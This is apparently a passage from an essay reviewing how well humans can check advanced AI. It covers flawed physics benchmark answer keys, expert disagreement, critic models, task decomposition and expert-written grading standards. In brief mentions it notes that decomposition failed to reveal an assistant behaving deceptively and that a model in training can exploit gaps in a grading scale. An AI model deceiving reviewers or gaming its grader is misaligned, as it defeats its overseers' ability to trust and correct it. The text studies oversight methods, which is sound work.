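For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for unpublished problems with hard-to-guess answers, and received 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Many were variations on a calculation from one of the specialist's recent papers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day, and someone in a neighbouring field longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

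Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues marked several of its answers wrong when they differed from the specialists' solutions. When they took these cases back to the specialists, they learned that the original solutions contained subtle errors. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in every case. A developer who had used the original solutions for training would have penalised the model for correct physics.

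The answer key for this test came from specialists' calculations, some of which were revised after Astra disagreed. When the answers matched, nobody had a reason to check again, so any mistake that a specialist and Astra both made would still be in the key. Some specialists had also used AI tools on their own problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely. But two separate calculations rarely produce the same unguessable number by accident, so most of the matches are good evidence that both were right.

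Chandra and colleagues did not have other physicists take the test. They base their conclusion that agents now match world experts at such calculations on how hard the problems are and how long people would take to solve them. The errors in the specialists' own solutions support this conclusion, because the specialists had chosen the problems themselves.

Older physics benchmarks have even more faults. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), professors and graduate researchers at Yale and elsewhere audited six of them. Of 308 apparent errors by models, the auditors traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the model itself. One question asked for an energy without stating a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. A grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent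 √6P/18.

These proportions are not a model's error rate. On four of the benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and faulty questions are bound to be common among those. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% once the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions. It still made real mistakes, sometimes working out every quantity needed and then answering a slightly different question.

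Auditors who see a model's answer might be swayed by it, as Shi and colleagues' raters apparently were. In physics, they can guard against this well by doing the calculation themselves. Ansari and colleagues had auditors derive their own solutions to CritPt, a benchmark whose official solutions are private. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against the auditors' solutions before anyone changed the questions, compared with a published score of 32.3% on a somewhat larger set. Most of the difference therefore came from how the answers were graded.

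### When experts disagree with each other

Physicists usually settle a disagreement by finding the mistake in a calculation. Many disagreements over professional judgement can't be settled that way, and in those cases it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to be better than the expert.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting a small Llama model to predict how each of nine experts had scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three of the experts were in language technology and six were from the IT industry. The best method for each expert exactly matched between 23% and 46% of that expert's scores.

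The researchers also asked the experts to explain how they scored. Adding each expert's stated criteria to a description of their background improved the predictions for one expert, made no difference for another and made them worse for the other seven. Perhaps the experts could not put their real standards into words. Their standards may also have changed, because they filled in the questionnaire after the original scoring. The model was small and dated, and a stronger one might have made better use of the criteria.

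When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point. This shows that experts don't always repeat their own scores, but the percentages could come from a sample of just eight, so they are weak evidence of how often experts change their minds.

Lin and colleagues argue that disagreement between experts is often legitimate, because reasonable people weigh novelty, risk and profit differently. They don't offer a way to tell legitimate disagreement from error. A developer could start by having experts score some items twice, as with preference ratings, to find the scores that are probably noise. If an expert gives the same score again, they can explain their reasons, and someone else can check the facts in them.

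Suppose two experts rate the market for a hospital device at 2 and 5. If the expert who gave the 5 relied on an inflated count of hospitals, and lowers the score after seeing the correct number, the disagreement came from an error. If both accept the same figures, but one wants a profit within two years and the other would wait ten, they are applying different standards, and an average of 3.5 would represent neither view. The developer then has to choose whose priorities the model should follow, or train it to explain both.

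This procedure works only when experts disagree. If they all make the same mistake, finding it requires an outside source or, as in physics, a model that reaches a different answer.

### Criticism that people can check

One proposal for keeping human review useful is to have a critic model look for faults in an answer and show them to the reviewer. The evidence is mixed. In their survey, Shi and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model, made individual reviewers better, but that the reviewer and the critic together did no better than the critic alone. In that case, the developer could save money by using only the critic.

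The corrected physics solutions are more encouraging, although nobody planned them as a test of critics. The specialists used Astra's conflicting answers to decide which of their calculations to recheck, and found errors they had missed. At Surge AI, models also flagged faulty criteria that experts and their reviewers had let through. Criticism seems to help most when the reviewer can test the objection independently, as a physicist can by redoing an integral. Someone judging whether a chatbot is lying may have only the critic's explanation.

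How a system presents its help also matters. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them any advice. This would preserve their unaided answers, including the corrections people stopped making when they saw suggestions, but Shi and colleagues haven't tested it on these tasks.

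### Splitting a task into parts

When an answer is too long or difficult to judge whole, dividing the task could help if a person can check each part, much as Lean checks a proof step by step. The main evidence for human reviewers comes from the experiment in which Gemini divided the tasks. Overall accuracy rose slightly, and corrections fell.

That experiment was a weak test of the idea on some tasks because the model left people so little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the parts, and 86.5% of sessions had nothing left to fill in, so people were mostly looking over completed work. A fairer test would leave more parts blank, including some the model was confident about, because reviewers most need to catch confident mistakes.

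Dividing some tasks also leaves out what the reviewer needs to judge. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Xu and colleagues in which the method helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In the newer experiment, Shi and colleagues had the model explain how each part related to the overall goal, but people still missed more of its errors.

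### From grading answers to setting standards

People could also stop grading individual answers and instead decide what a good answer must achieve. Microsoft's diagnosis study comes closest to demonstrating this. Physicians wrote the five-point scale and the rules for what information the simulated case should reveal, and models applied both thousands of times. When physicians reviewed 508 of the simulation's responses, they flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate. The scale worked well partly because each case came with a confirmed diagnosis. Microsoft used the scale to test a system, so the study doesn't show how well it would work in training, where a model can learn to exploit its gaps.

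Physicists may have a similar role in choosing problems. Chandra and colleagues report that current agents tend to propose questions about details people would find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original proves too hard. They base this on their own experience and conversations rather than measurements, and other researchers may have had better results.

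Setting standards is least promising where experts can't say what their standards are. For seven of the nine experts who scored business proposals, the written criteria made a model worse at predicting their scores. A developer in that position might learn more from examples the expert has scored twice.

Even in exact subjects, experts often make mistakes when they first write test questions and reference answers. Specialists in condensed matter physics wrote the 50 questions of CMT-Benchmark, one of six benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited. The auditors had to repair 29 questions and discard another, mostly because of faults that were found only when someone compared the questions and reference answers with the models' responses.
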